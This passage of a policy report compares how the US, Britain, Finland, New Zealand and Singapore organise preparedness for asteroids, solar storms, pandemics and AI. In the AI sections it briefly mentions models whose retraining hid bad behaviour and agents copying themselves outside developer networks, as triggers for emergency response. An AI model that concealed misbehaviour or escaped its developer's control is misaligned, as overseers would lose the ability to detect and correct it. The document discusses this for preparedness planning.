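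Waiting would do no harm at first, but a long enough delay could rule out the best missions because orbits allow launches only at certain times. Many participants wanted more information immediately but doubted that anyone would pay for it until the danger was more certain. Slow-moving risks in general pose this problem, because certainty may come only after the cheapest chance to act has passed.

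The exercise also showed that neither the United States nor other countries had a clear process for choosing a space mission. FEMA had no disaster plan specifically for an asteroid, though participants thought planners could adapt existing ones. On the feedback forms, 91 percent of respondents said they felt better prepared, but this measures their confidence rather than how they would perform.

### The alert over 2024 YR4

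A real alert followed within a year. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. It was about 60 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032.

Astronomers and space agencies had already agreed, through two international groups that the United Nations endorses, on when to act:

| Action | Chance of impact | Minimum size | Time until impact |
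|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments | More than 1 percent | 10 meters | Any |
| Begin planning space missions | More than 1 percent | 50 meters | Within 50 years |
| Begin preparations on the ground | More than 10 percent | 20 meters | Within 20 years |

The estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice on January 29. Space agencies began discussing what to do. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Six days later it had fallen to 0.004 percent.

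This rise and fall was normal. Early observations leave a long strip of space where the asteroid might be on the day it passes, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covers. Each new observation shortens the strip. While the Earth is still inside it, the Earth's share grows and the estimate rises. Once the strip is short enough to exclude the Earth, the estimate falls sharply. NASA had warned from the start that this was the most likely outcome, so the drop did little damage to its credibility.

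The thresholds made the response proportionate. When the estimate was 3 percent, governments needed better observations, and astronomers obtained them, partly with the James Webb Space Telescope. Officials never had to decide whether to evacuate a city, because the estimate stayed well below 10 percent. The alert was still an easy test, because it lasted two months, cost little and ended before anyone had to pay for a spacecraft.

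### Solar storms

Space weather is the effect of solar eruptions on the Earth and nearby space. A strong eruption can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, drive electric currents through power lines and disrupt satellites and radio. In 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A much larger one could damage transformers that take a year or more to replace.

The National Science and Technology Council set up a working group on space weather in 2014. In October 2020 Congress gave it a legal basis in the PROSWIFT Act, which also divided the work among agencies. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues civilian forecasts. NASA and the National Science Foundation do research, the Geological Survey monitors Earth's magnetic field from the ground, and the Defense Department covers military needs.

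Congress also created an outside advisory group with equal numbers of academics, company representatives and users of the forecasts. Users such as electricity companies are valuable members because they know whether a forecast came in time, which a physicist can't tell from its accuracy.

NOAA rates geomagnetic storms from G1 to G5. Its forecasters can usually see an eruption leave the Sun one to three days before it reaches Earth. But they cannot tell how severe the storm will be until the eruption passes a spacecraft about a million miles from Earth, which leaves 15 minutes to an hour of warning. Power companies therefore have to decide in advance what they will do at each level.

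On May 8 and 9, 2024, the working group held an exercise that simulated a series of solar storms striking while astronauts were on the Moon. The next day a real G5 storm arrived, the first in more than 20 years. NOAA had warned power companies and satellite operators, and no major blackout followed, although some farmers had to stop planting because the satellite guidance on their tractors failed. The storm was a better test than 2024 YR4 because it reached Earth, but it was much weaker than the worst storms on record.

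Willis and colleagues use solar storms, which were not among their six threats, to illustrate that a risk can be reduced at many points. Engineers can harden equipment or shut it down automatically on a warning, companies can store spare transformers, and FEMA can keep supplies for people who lose power anyway. Because different organizations control these steps, a working group is more useful here than for a problem that one agency could fix.

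### Lessons for AI and engineered diseases

The asteroid and space-weather groups have an advantage because the hazards they study do not try to evade detection. Anyone with a good telescope can check an asteroid's orbit. TechSpot quotes Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defense officer, as saying that a large impact is potentially the only natural disaster that people can predict years ahead and prevent. A terrorist, however, can choose a pathogen that existing tests miss. AI evaluators have a related difficulty. Willis and colleagues cite early research in which retraining a model hid its bad behavior instead of removing it.

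Thresholds are also easier to agree on when nobody loses money over them. No company's profits depend on whether astronomers issue a warning at 1 percent or 2 percent. But an AI threshold could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and a country that reports a new disease may lose tourists and exports within days. The developer or government with the best information would have a reason to argue that the threshold had not been reached.

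Officials could reduce this problem by basing thresholds on events instead of probabilities. Nobody can say whether the chance of losing control of an AI model is 1 percent, but investigators can establish whether an agent copied itself to a computer outside its developer's network. A confirmed copy could trigger a call between the developer, CAISSI and CISA within an hour. For a disease, the trigger might be confirmation that a flu strain that had previously infected only animals is spreading between people. The triggers Panjabi wants for biological threats could work this way.

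As with 2024 YR4, the earliest triggers should lead to limited actions, such as more testing or a briefing, and only strong evidence should lead to a travel ban or an order to shut down a model, so that false alarms do little harm. But this approach can be too slow. With an asteroid, there are usually years between the first warning and the last chance to act, while a virus or an AI agent could pass several thresholds in a week, so the officials in charge would need permission to skip steps.

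A single technical lead would be harder to arrange for biological threats and AI than for the hazards that NASA and NOAA monitor. Those two agencies have the instruments, the specialists and the duty to warn, so other agencies rarely dispute their figures. The CDC could play that role in counting human cases, but not in determining who made a virus. CAISI is the natural choice for AI, but the companies know more about their models than it does and could challenge its findings.

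The asteroid group may also be harmonious partly because it has not had to make divisive decisions. A nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid discovered late, and participants in the 2024 exercise raised concerns that using one would violate international law. A partly successful deflection could also move the impact point from one country to another. If governments had to make that choice, the politics would be at least as bitter as those of AI.

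The working habits would transfer more easily than the thresholds. CAISSI and FEMA could hold an exercise every two years, publish the gaps it revealed, and report at the next exercise which gaps they had closed. They could also copy the liaison post by placing a FEMA planner at CAISSI, at a cost of about one salary. Testers who found something alarming would then already know someone who could advise them on what to tell hospitals and power companies.

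## Britain: one department in charge of each risk

When a catastrophe doesn't clearly belong to one American agency, officials may have to choose a lead agency after it has begun. The British government tries to settle this in advance by making one department responsible for each serious risk. That department estimates the danger, plans for it and normally leads the response. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, coordinates the other departments. After COVID-19, a public inquiry recommended ending the lead-department system for the largest emergencies, but the government chose to keep it and strengthen the Cabinet Office.

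### How officials score a risk

The system starts with the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified account of the most serious emergencies Britain could face over the next few years. The government publishes a version, the National Risk Register, which leaves out some sensitive subjects. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, from floods and power failures to attacks on satellites.

The department that owns a risk describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version that is still plausible. It then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact on the scales in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026):

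| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2 percent | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 percent | Limited |
| 3 | 1 to 5 percent | Moderate |
| 4 | 5 to 25 percent | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25 percent | Catastrophic |

The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. Expert panels with independent chairs review the results. A pandemic scenario in which half the population falls ill scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

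These scales work well for comparing a flood with a terrorist attack, but they are too coarse for the rarest dangers. A supervolcanic eruption and a 3-kilometer asteroid impact would both score 1 for likelihood, although the eruption is several hundred times more likely according to RAND's figures. The highest impact rating is "catastrophic", so a disaster that killed thousands of people could get the same score as one that ended civilization.

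### From the lead department to COBR

The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (July 2025) says the government uses lead departments to plan for every risk in the classified assessment. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) lists who leads on each kind of emergency and at which stage. The list appears to date from August 2023, before the government added seven risks to the 2026 register.

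Local services handle most emergencies. Police, fire services, councils and health bodies each have legal duties under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, and they plan together in local resilience forums. The lead department steps in when an emergency is too large or complicated for local services. In a national power failure, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity, while the health and education departments looked after hospitals and schools.

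The Cabinet Office would coordinate all this through its COBR Directorate, a permanent staff formed in 2025. The directorate combined a team that worked on long-term preparedness with one that managed crises, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

COBR is the government's crisis committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where it meets. It has no fixed membership. The Prime Minister or another minister chairs it, depending on the emergency, and officials can also meet without ministers. In May 2026 the government used its crisis structures to bring home more than 20 British nationals after a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius, an operation that required work both abroad and in Britain.

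COBR has no separate legal powers over departments. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that his only powers were to call a meeting that people had to attend, talk to the Treasury about a department's money, or get the Prime Minister to reprimand its minister (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

### Scientific advice in an emergency

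The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives COBR a single source of scientific advice. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser normally chairs it and chooses experts to suit the emergency. Unlike PCAST, SAGE works mainly during emergencies. It can estimate how fast a disease will spread under different restrictions, but ministers have to decide whether slowing the disease justifies the loss of schooling, jobs and freedom.

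That division of work makes sense only if ministers ask the right questions and can explain how they used the answers. The government did not publish SAGE's membership and minutes until May 2020, so outside scientists could not properly check the advice behind the first lockdown. The UK Government's March 2026 response to the COVID-19 inquiry's second report acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. SAGE has had new guidance since December 2024, and its staff now try to involve experts before an emergency begins.

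### A flu plan for a coronavirus

Before COVID-19, pandemic influenza was one of the highest risks on the register. The 2017 edition described a flu pandemic that could make half the population ill and kill up to 750,000 people. The health department was in charge of the risk. In its 2011 national strategy, it assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it planned to treat patients, keep services running and vaccinate people once a vaccine was ready. The government stockpiled antiviral drugs and protective equipment.

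Officials listed other new infectious diseases as a separate and much smaller risk. In a 2023 House of Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2023), a peer recalled that planners had expected a coronavirus outbreak to cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain. The peer also said that Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil emergencies, had told a committee that other governments regarded the British assessment as a "gold standard".

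The planners had therefore prepared for a disaster deadlier than COVID-19, but had expected a different disease. Antiviral drugs for flu did not work against the coronavirus, and scientists had no vaccine they could quickly adapt. Mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine could have slowed the virus, but the flu strategy gave officials little reason to build the capacity for them on a large scale.

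Exercises had exposed some of these problems. In 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, and led to a recommendation that officials compare quarantine with self-isolation. Later that year, Exercise Cygnus found that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. Some of the follow-up work stopped when the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

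SAGE first met about COVID-19 on January 22, 2020, and COBR met two days later, chaired by Health Secretary Matt Hancock. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting on the virus until March 2. Three weeks later he announced a national lockdown, which affected schools, businesses, borders and the police as well as hospitals. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, later said that "too much was asked" of the health department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

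Central government also lacked local information. Angela Eagle, the Security Minister since 2026, represents part of the Wirral, near Liverpool, in Parliament. She told the National Resilience Committee that national data had put the number of people there who needed to shield at 8,000 or 9,000. The true figure was three or four times as high, and local groups organized food deliveries themselves.

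### The Inquiry's report and the government's answer

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, the *Module 1 Report*, in July 2024. In her statement on the report, Hallett concluded that the government had neither applied nor adapted the 2011 strategy, and that emergency planning had "failed the citizens of all four nations".

The Inquiry's main objection to lead departments was that a pandemic requires decisions across the whole government, while the health department had limited ability to direct anyone else (summarized in NHS Providers, 2024). It therefore wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect most of society at once. The Cabinet Office would also monitor other departments' work and take problems to a committee of senior ministers.

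The Inquiry made ten recommendations. The government accepted some of the main ones and changed or declined others:

| Recommendation | Government's decision | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single ministerial committee, chaired by the Prime Minister or deputy | Accepted the committee but chose a different chair | National Security Council (Resilience) set up in July 2024 |
| An end to lead departments for whole-system emergencies | Declined, but the Cabinet Office now shares the lead | New crisis handbook and guidance for departments |
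| Less reliance on single worst-case scenarios | Partly accepted | Review under way, with changes from 2027 |
| A single UK-wide emergency strategy | Declined | Separate action plan published in July 2025 |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Accepted | Exercise Pegasus held in autumn 2025 |
| Exercise findings published within three months | Allowed up to 12 months | Pegasus report due in winter 2026 |
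| Regular use of red teams, outsiders who challenge plans | Accepted | Red team used in the 2026 review of national capabilities |
| An independent statutory body | Declined in favor of expert panels | Pilot in December 2025, full program not running by July 2026 |

In its July 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) agreed that whole-system risks needed stronger central leadership but argued that this leadership should support the lead departments, which already had expertise, policy tools and relationships with the industries involved. If the Cabinet Office duplicated their work, companies and local services might not know whom to contact.

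The Cabinet Office now leads jointly with the responsible department on each whole-system risk. Together they have written operational plans for every catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take charge of the response. These thresholds could prevent a hurried change of leadership like the one between HHS and FEMA in March 2020. But the plans are internal, so nobody outside government can tell whether the thresholds are clear or would be reached too late.

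The government also updated its crisis handbook, the Amber Book, for the first time in more than a decade. Markson (2025), in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, reports that the government created a new senior post to direct the response to a catastrophic crisis. The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish detailed guidance on what each department must do, but it did not publish this guidance, the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), until November 26, 2026. The 79-page document gives departments a common standard, but they will use it partly to assess themselves.

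The government declined to write a single UK-wide strategy, which it called "unwieldy", because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run many of their own services, including health. This is a reasonable objection to a single document, though a virus would cross the internal borders within days. A committee of ministers from the four governments now meets to coordinate their plans.

The government accepted that outsiders could help prevent groupthink but considered a new independent statutory organization unnecessary. Instead, it asked the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, to convene expert panels with outside chairs. The panels would read plans, interview officials and publish recommendations, subject to secrecy rules. They were due to start work in April 2026, but in July the Cabinet Office was still applying lessons from the pilot.

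The panels could offer good advice, but they would be less independent than the body the Inquiry wanted. The Academy would convene them on the Cabinet Office's instructions, to examine plans the Cabinet Office had helped write. A future government could also end them without asking Parliament.

### Pegasus and the new pandemic plans

Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. On three main days between September and November 2025, it brought together ministers, officials from the four governments and local resilience forums. Its early findings contributed to a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, which sets out improvements through 2030.

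Officials may have learned a lot from Pegasus, but the public has little evidence of what went wrong. NASA ran an asteroid exercise in April 2024 and published a detailed report on it later that year. A faster British report would have let hospitals and councils fix weaknesses before another winter, and let Parliament check whether the new strategy addressed them.

The pandemic plans no longer assume that the next disease will be flu, which was the most obvious mistake of the earlier plans. They cover five routes of transmission: through the air, by touch, through blood or sex, through food or water, and by insects and other carriers. But the register still gives a single worst case in which half the population falls ill, the same share as in the old flu scenario. A disease that infected fewer people but killed a third of them would require different decisions about hospitals and schools,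 so planners need several scenarios even if the public register shows only one.

A high position on the national register also does not ensure that every organization prioritizes a risk. In March 2026 the board of NHS England, which runs the health service in England, asked why its strategic risk register included cyberattacks but not a pandemic. NHS England's *Risk management* explains that the national register covers risks to the country, while its own covers risks to the organization. That distinction is logical, but a severe pandemic would threaten the organization as well as the country.

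The government plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. The 2027 exercise will simulate attacks on Britain that combine military and other methods. Defence Online (2026) reports that officials are also revising the "War Books", secret plans for a national crisis that they last updated in 2004.

### The dispute over lead departments

McGuinness defended the lead-department model before the National Resilience Committee in July 2026. He argued that departments hold the legal powers and oversee the public agencies that would carry out much of the work, so the Cabinet Office would have to act through them anyway. He also warned that a country that ran every crisis from one place might be able to handle only one at a time.

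Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, pointed out that Parliament holds each cabinet minister accountable for a department's money. If the Cabinet Office took over planning for floods, another minister would still control the budget for flood defenses. Ed de Minckwitz, who helped write the government's 2022 resilience framework, doubted that Britain had the money or administrative capacity for an agency like FEMA.

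Hargreaves, who was still in charge of civil emergencies, also objected that departments might treat preparedness as somebody else's job if a separate organization took it over. Eagle added that such an organization would have to prepare for everything without departments' specialist knowledge.

But the same witnesses described serious problems. Neville-Jones recalled that departments would agree in the Cabinet Office, but the lead minister would do something different when the time came. She had helped design Britain's National Security Council to bring other departments into decisions earlier. De Minckwitz said departments could not be left to "mark their own homework", and that naming one lead department could make the others stop worrying about a risk's effects on their own services.

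The department in charge of a risk describes the worst case for the register, scores it, writes the plan and leads the response. If it underestimates the danger, as planners did with coronaviruses, the same error can affect all four steps. Expert panels can catch some of these mistakes, but the department still has a reason to avoid a scenario that would require spending it cannot afford.

Opposition peers have also criticized the decision to keep the model. In a debate on Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, one peer complained of "nobody taking charge in times of crisis". Shared leadership might make this problem worse if the Cabinet Office and a department each wait for the other to act.

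The Inquiry and the government both want departments to contribute their expertise and the Cabinet Office to coordinate whole-system emergencies, but they disagree about who is finally responsible for preparations. The Inquiry's answer is clearer, because a single minister would have to explain if the plans for schools, borders and hospitals did not fit together. Lead departments make more sense for a drought or an animal disease, where one department controls most of the response.

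### A chief risk officer

Many large companies have a chief risk officer, an executive who questions other managers' risk estimates and checks that they are preparing. In 2021 a House of Lords committee proposed a similar post for the British government, at the head of a new office for preparedness and resilience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research group, also supported a government chief risk officer that year. In its 2022 framework, the government instead created a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office.

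The idea returned in a different form in November 2026. The National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called the government complacent and criticized plans that treated each emergency separately, when several could happen at once. It recommended a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior grade in a department. (The five local chief resilience officers the government has introduced have a much narrower job.)

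Eagle had rejected the idea of a minister solely for resilience in July. She argued that her own post, which covers policing and terrorism at the Home Office as well as resilience at the Cabinet Office, suited risks that cross departmental boundaries. McGuinness thought a junior minister would achieve little without support from someone senior. The committee's proposal partly addresses his concern, because the new minister would sit in the cabinet, but even a cabinet minister would achieve little if the Prime Minister ignored them.

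A chief resilience officer would get departments to improve their plans, while a chief risk officer would judge whether their estimates and plans were good enough. Someone who held both jobs would be judging plans they had helped to shape, the same conflict of interest that departments have when they assess their own work. Because the Cabinet Office now shares responsibility for the largest risks, a chief risk officer should work outside the team that writes the plans and have the right to report disagreements to ministers and Parliament.

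### Where AI fits

British officials divide risks into acute ones, such as an explosion or epidemic, and chronic ones, which cause harm gradually. They classify AI as chronic and include it in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a July 2025 assessment of 26 long-term problems. The analysis uses a different method from the register's two scales.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not commit the government either way, but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. That department also contains the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, so it has more relevant expertise than any other. Its AI register does not appear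 to be public.

The July 2026 national register includes new risks of failures in digital systems and attacks on data infrastructure. Departments must also consider how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier. This works well when AI adds to a familiar danger. For example, the department responsible for water already has to plan for an attack on the water supply.

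It works less well for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and spreads across computer networks. That would be an acute emergency, even if the technology behind it had developed over years. The classified assessment may include such a scenario, but Jarvis did not mention one. If it does not, no department has to score the scenario, and the national capabilities review does not test Britain's readiness for it.

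The government could add an escaped agent to the register without claiming to know its exact probability, because the likelihood bands are wide and officials could publish a range of scores if experts disagreed. Officials would also have to choose a lead department. The science department knows the developers, but it does not run hospitals, power networks or the police. If the agent began to disrupt those services, the department would be in much the same position as the health department in early 2020, so the Cabinet Office would need to take charge of the wider response from the first day.

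## Permanent preparedness bodies in Finland, New Zealand and Singapore

Finland, New Zealand and Singapore each have five to six million people. All three keep officials planning together between crises. While Britain makes one department responsible for each risk, Finland relies more on a well-funded agency that works with companies, New Zealand on a committee of top civil servants, and Singapore on a chain of committees that leads up to the Cabinet.

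### Finland's division of work

Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia, and its governments have long planned for a war or blockade that would cut off imports. Under a model called comprehensive security, public authorities, companies, voluntary organizations and citizens help keep the country running.

Finland's main plan is the Security Strategy for Society. It sets out seven vital functions, including leadership, defense, internal security and the economy, and makes ministries responsible for protecting them. The ministries keep their own budgets and legal powers. The government adopted the current version in January 2025, replacing one from 2017, according to the Security Committee's *The renewed Security Strategy for Society was adopted* (2025).

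The Security Committee, a group of senior officials from across the government, wrote the strategy. Its chair in 2025 was Esa Pulkkinen, the top civil servant in the defense ministry. The committee mostly prepares statements and recommendations at the request of a ministry or another member. If the health ministry neglected its part of the plan, the committee could point this out, but only the government could make the ministry act.

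Finland's government has also been changing how it manages security at the highest level. It issued a resolution on a new operating model in April 2026, according to Report.az's *Government of Finland issues resolution on National Security Concept*. The same project produced a National Security Concept, which covers threats ranging from Russia to street gangs.

### Stockpiles, a fund and pools of companies

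The National Emergency Supply Agency has more practical power than the Security Committee because it has money and goods. Its roughly 100 employees work under the economy ministry. Its stocks include fuel, grain and medical supplies, though the exact contents and locations are secret. It also pays some companies to stay ready to produce or deliver essential goods in a crisis.

The agency manages a fund outside the ordinary state budget. In 2024 the balance sheet stood at €2.1 billion, or about €375 per resident, according to slides from the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025). The money comes from a fee on energy. Until 2026 the fee fell mainly on fossil fuels, so the revenue would have shrunk as Finns switched to cleaner energy.

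A law that took effect on April 1, 2026 increased the fee and moved most of it to electricity. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* puts the expected income for 2026 at about €66 million, up from €38 million in 2024. The fee pays for preparations. The agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, now come from the state budget, so Parliament reviews the cost of the staff each year.

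The law also turned the agency from a public body into a government agency, which clarified its standing as an authority. Other ministries will help direct its work through a new steering group, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026).

The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) reports that, under the old arrangement, ministries did not track what they spent on security of supply and the state budget did not show it separately, so nobody could tell whether the total was enough. The auditors also warned of hidden risks in companies that the fund owns. A dedicated fund protects preparedness spending from yearly budget fights but can make that spending harder to check.

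Companies take part through about 30 pools, each covering one industry. One pool deals with deliveries, and another works to keep payments and banking services running. The network includes 1,500 companies that the government considers critical, according to the Confederation of Finnish Industries' *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*.

For example, the Chemical Industry Federation of Finland, an industry association, hosts the fuel and gas pools under an agreement with the supply agency. In these pools, companies and officials plan for shortages, take courses and hold exercises. Competing companies can therefore work out in advance how they would share a damaged terminal, and officials learn which manager to call. According to the federation's *Security of Supply*, companies pay no fee to participate but cover their own travel.

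Business leaders also have formal roles at a higher level. The government invited Topi Manner, chief executive of the telecommunications company Elisa, to chair the National Emergency Supply Council until the end of 2026. The council brings together authorities, companies and voluntary organizations to analyze threats and suggest improvements. The supply agency's board also includes company representatives. Business leaders bring knowledge that officials lack, but they may favor plans that would pay their industries, which is another reason for clearer accounts.

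COVID-19 showed that Finland was better at storing emergency supplies than at buying them in a crisis. When it opened its stockpile in March 2020, it had masks that many other countries lacked. But the supply agency then bought more amid panic buying, and some were unfit for hospitals. The delivery contained 2 million masks and 230,000 respirators, according to Knowledge (XXG), which is a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source. The agency's head resigned. The auditors found that changes to the agency since then had helped it spend more cost-effectively.

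### New Zealand's committee of chief executives

New Zealand's crisis committee, the Officials' Committee for Domestic and External Security Coordination (ODESC), dates from 1987. Its members are chief executives, the career civil servants who run government departments. The head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) chairs it and invites the colleagues needed for each crisis.

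DPMC's *National Resilience System Handbook* (2026) describes three levels of meetings. A working group first establishes what is happening. A Watch Group of more senior officials then coordinates the agencies, and everyone who attends must be able to commit their agency's resources. ODESC meets if the chief executives need to set priorities or advise ministers. Ministers do not attend any of these meetings. There is no standing Cabinet committee for crises, so the Prime Minister decides which ministers to bring together.

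A permanent DPMC team prepares the meetings, runs exercises, reviews each crisis afterwards and always has a member on call. Officials consider activating the system if any of eight conditions applies. For example, a problem may be too large for one agency, have no obvious lead agency, or arise while the people needed are already handling another crisis. Officials can also meet about a problem that might satisfy one of the conditions later.

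ODESC has no special legal powers, its decisions do not override agencies' legal duties, and it depends on its members' budgets. It can still be effective in a short crisis. In September 2017 a break in a private pipeline disrupted Auckland's fuel supply for ten days, and no agency had been assigned to lead the response. ODESC confirmed the business ministry as lead, the military supplied truck drivers, and other agencies worked out delivery routes with the city.

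The committee moved even faster after the terrorist attacks on two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. The police commissioner alerted the chair within 20 minutes of the first attack, and 14 chief executives met three hours later. ODESC met eight times over the next three weeks. The police led the response, but another department took charge of the national remembrance service.

### Who handles each risk

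In September 2025 the New Zealand Cabinet replaced four overlapping roles with two. A strategic coordination agency works on a risk in advance, and a lead agency prepares for and manages the response. DPMC assigns both and publishes the list. These were some of the assignments in July 2026:

| Risk | Coordinates work in advance | Leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Ministry for cities, environment, regions and transport | National Emergency Management Agency |
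| Disease outbreak | Ministry of Health | Ministry of Health |
| Terrorist attack | DPMC | Police |
| Major cyber incident | DPMC and the electronic intelligence agency | The organization attacked, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Disruption from emerging technologies | DPMC | No agency listed |

Separating the roles lets each agency concentrate on its own work, an advantage that Britain's model lacks. The ministry working to reduce earthquake damage, for instance, can focus on building rules and land use while emergency managers prepare for the next earthquake. But the two agencies have to share what they know, and either could assume that the other has dealt with a problem.

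The last row does not cover an AI system that gets out of control without causing an ordinary cyber incident. ODESC could choose a lead agency at its first meeting, as it did for the pipeline, but that agency would not have practiced for the job.

Cabinet also created a National Resilience Board in 2025 to look at long-term weaknesses across all these risks. The head of DPMC chairs this board as well, so the same person oversees preparation and crisis response.

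### ODESC in the pandemic

New Zealand was poorly prepared for COVID-19 despite having had a standing crisis committee for more than 30 years. In *Co-ordination of the all-of-government response*, the Office of the Auditor-General found that some plans were outdated and confusing. No central body checked whether agencies had written or updated them, and agencies had not fully carried out recommendations from earlier exercises.

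The Ministry of Health was supposed to coordinate the whole response. On March 11, 2020, the chair of ODESC told ministers that he had appointed a separate official to do this, and the ministry concentrated on health. By late March, ODESC had grown to 40 agencies, which were using its meetings to exchange updates rather than set priorities. The chair stopped calling the meetings in early April.

A small group of officials known as the Quin took over much of the daily leadership. Its members included the two officials with the main legal powers over epidemics and emergencies. The Office of the Auditor-General reports that most people interviewed thought the new arrangements were necessary and effective. But the Quin had no terms of reference, and some officials did not know who could make which decisions. At one of the two main coordination sites, only 13 percent of the staff from outside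 the emergency management agency were trained in the standard response system.

New Zealand still did well at first. The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) that the early strategy of eliminating the virus saved many lives, but that the government did not adapt soon enough to later variants. The early success is hard to credit to a standing committee, since ODESC had stopped meeting during part of the most successful period. New Zealand could also close its borders more easily than most countries, so its low death toll is little evidence of how well its committees worked.

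The inquiry's first phase made 39 recommendations, the first of which was a permanent team at the center of government to coordinate pandemic preparations, according to RNZ's *What are the recommendations of the Covid-19 inquiry?* (2024). The second phase made a similar recommendation. In July 2026 the government instead gave the Ministry of Health both pandemic roles and left DPMC with general oversight. It also declined to set formal expectations for chief executives on pandemic preparedness, according to 1News' *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (2026).

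The ministry has the medical knowledge, but in March 2020 it stopped leading the wider response within days. If the government wants it to lead again, it should decide in advance when DPMC would take over. A new Emergency Management Act came into force in September 2026, but its provisions on lead agencies take effect later, according to the National Party's *Laws passed to strengthen emergency management system*.

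New Zealand faced a fuel crisis in 2026 when the war with Iran almost stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which supplies the Asian refineries that New Zealand buys from. Since January 2025, importers have had to hold enough petrol for 28 days, jet fuel for 24 and diesel for 21, according to Supermarket News' *MBIE Assesses Fuel Security*. Officials called the fuel companies together under an existing plan, and in March the government published a four-phase response.

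Diesel was the weak point in New Zealand's fuel supply. Buddle Findlay's *Fuel Framework* notes that the government looked into extra storage in 2022 but did not go ahead with it. In 2026 it was urgently paying for tanks that would add about nine days' supply. New Zealand had no equivalent of the Finnish fund to pay for storage earlier.

### Singapore's two committees

Singapore's system puts ministers in the line of command. The Homefront Crisis Ministerial Committee gives political direction and reports to the Cabinet. K. Shanmugam, the Coordinating Minister for National Security and Home Affairs Minister, chairs it. Below it, the Homefront Crisis Executive Group, led by the top civil servant in the home affairs ministry, brings together the top civil servants from the ministries and the heads of other agencies.

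The executive group began as a team for responding to hijackings and hostage-taking, according to the Civil Service College's *Singapore’s Whole-of-Government Approach in Crisis Management*. It also handled a hotel collapse in 1986. The 2003 SARS epidemic showed that a disease could disrupt the whole country, and in 2004 the government reorganized the group to include every ministry.

The committees get their power from the ministers and officials who sit on them. Ministries hold the legal powers and, according to an older profile by the Asian Disaster Reduction Center, pay for disaster work from their own budgets. The government deals with companies, which do not sit on the committees, through ministries and regulations, such as a long-standing rule that rice importers must keep reserves.

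Between crises, Singapore uses Whole-of-Government Integrated Risk Management, in which ministries identify risks that involve several departments and their top civil servants review them together. A separate program, started in 2004, looks for early signs of unfamiliar threats. Singapore does not appear to publish a national risk register with scores, so outsiders cannot check whether integrated risk management helps ministries find risks that one ministry alone would miss.

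The executive group normally works for days, weeks or at most months, but it ran for two and a half years during COVID-19. Its chairman, Pang Kin Keong, said that short of war or a national emergency, officials had not planned for anything like it, according to the Public Service Division's *Taking on the Pandemic Challenges as One Public Service*. Singapore had one of the lowest death rates in the world, but the virus spread rapidly through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, who made up more than 90 percent of confirmed cases in 2020. The government acknowledged in a 2023 review of its performance that it should have handled the dormitories better.

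In 2026 the government activated the committees again to deal with fuel and food supplies during the Middle East conflict. By early April the ministers had been meeting for several weeks. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said they were updating old plans and writing new ones, Mothership (2026) reported. The agenda included electricity, food prices and diplomacy, which shows why it is useful for ministers from different fields to meet together.

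### What size and conscription explain

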